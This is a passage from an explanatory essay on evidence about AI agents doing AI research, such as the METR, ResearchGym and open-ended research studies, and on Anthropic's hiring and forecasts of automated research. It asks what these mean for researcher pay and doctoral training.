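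Models did worse when the task required judgement. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise found that AI's recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs can easily train models on them. AI researchers had predicted in Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

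Another way to test whether AI can come up with new ideas is to hide a known method and see whether the AI can invent one as good. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports such a test, built from five published papers. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 received each paper's data, scoring code and starting methods, but not the paper's new method. It improved on the starting methods in only one of 15 attempts. Its recurring faults included managing time poorly and being too confident in weak ideas. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the success rate is probably higher with newer ones.

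Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They assigned the agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data have changed in ways that make a model unreliable. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who had written the original submission then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers. One paper received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

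The agents did nearly all the engineering alone, although people had to fix one software bug. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed computers, which most of the study's collaborators had not expected. They began with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole sum in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

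Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers who led the study are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, as they acknowledge. The labs have released stronger models since the summer, so the results are already becoming dated. Perhaps most importantly for pay, nobody knows how much of a frontier lab's progress depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on improving a known score.

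Still, the cost of the experiment shows why judgement could become so valuable. The $3,000 is less than the $3,500 a day that Anthropic records for an average employee. Leaving aside the computing for experiments, a lab could pay for more than 400 such attempts with one employee's yearly cost, but it would need someone who could tell which were worth keeping.

### What hiring shows so far

If AI were already replacing researchers, labs would be expected to hire fewer of them relative to other staff. There is little sign of this at Anthropic. The number of researchers there grew by about 150 per cent in a year, according to LinkedIn-based figures from People in AI, while the total workforce grew at a yearly rate of roughly 170 per cent between the end of 2024 and September 2026. The periods do not match exactly, so the difference between the two rates means little.

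Rapid hiring could also hide substantial automation. With 2.5 times as many researchers, Anthropic would be running 2.5 times as many projects if each took as much human time as before, and more than six times as many if AI had cut that time by 60 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening from the number of researchers, and labs do not publish how many projects they run.

The mix of junior and senior staff is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers have long experience on average, which could be because the lab gives beginners' tasks to AI, but could equally be because it avoids the risk of testing newcomers, as in Terviö's model. An average from one date also can't show whether the mix has changed. The fall in young programmers' employment is a poor guide too, because few of them did research. Separating these effects would require several years of data from the same lab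 on researchers' pay, their experience and the tasks AI had taken over.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. But Anthropic also says in the filing that it believes concentrated talent matters more than the number of people, as 杨 reported. Both can be true in the task model, since a lab can need fewer people for each project and value the best of them more.

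### Will new researchers arrive too late?

Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which research at Anthropic is close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November the company announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. If these forecasts are right, a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will graduate several years after labs stop needing most human researchers.

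However, Lifland and colleagues call AI researchers superhuman roughly when a company would rather have only them than the world's best human researchers without AI. This definition doesn't cover whether adding people to the AI would help, which is what labs would actually have to decide. Human researchers could still be worth a great deal after that point. They would have much less to offer once AI could automate all white-collar work, which the forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of happening before 2028.

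These forecasts also change quickly. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent, and METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. METR's time horizons are also hard to project. At the current rate, they would reach more than a thousand years of work by late 2031, which mainly shows that the trend is a poor guide to a date five years away. But even if they doubled only once a year, they would reach about 860 hours by then, or five months of full-time work. It would therefore be unwise to plan on AI remaining limited to tasks that take a few days.

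Pay can rise today because labs expect to automate research. Suppose a lab thinks that automating research six months before its rivals is worth $10 billion. Each week of that lead is then worth about $385 million, so the lab could pay up to that much for an irreplaceable person who would bring the date forward by a week. It could make such an offer even if it expected to need hardly any researchers three years later. More doctoral places would not reduce this kind of pay, because research would be automated before the students graduated.

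The case for training people is stronger if judgement stays scarce. Doctoral students practise choosing questions and defending their answers, the skills in which Kirgis and colleagues found agents weakest, and they contribute to research long before they graduate. A country that cuts its programmes because of a forecast for 2027 could not quickly replace the missing researchers if the forecast was wrong. Short courses are a safer response to this uncertainty, since someone who trains for a few months can be useful before the next generation of models arrives.

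But judgement may not stay scarce for long. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, labs could use their verdicts to train better agents. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Automation could also leave fewer people able to judge which ideas are promising. Beginners learn to do this partly by running experiments and seeing them fail. If AI runs the experiments, labs have even less reason to employ beginners, and fewer people will get that practice. Universities might then become more important to the supply of senior researchers, if they teach students to direct and check AI's work rather than to do the tasks it has taken over.
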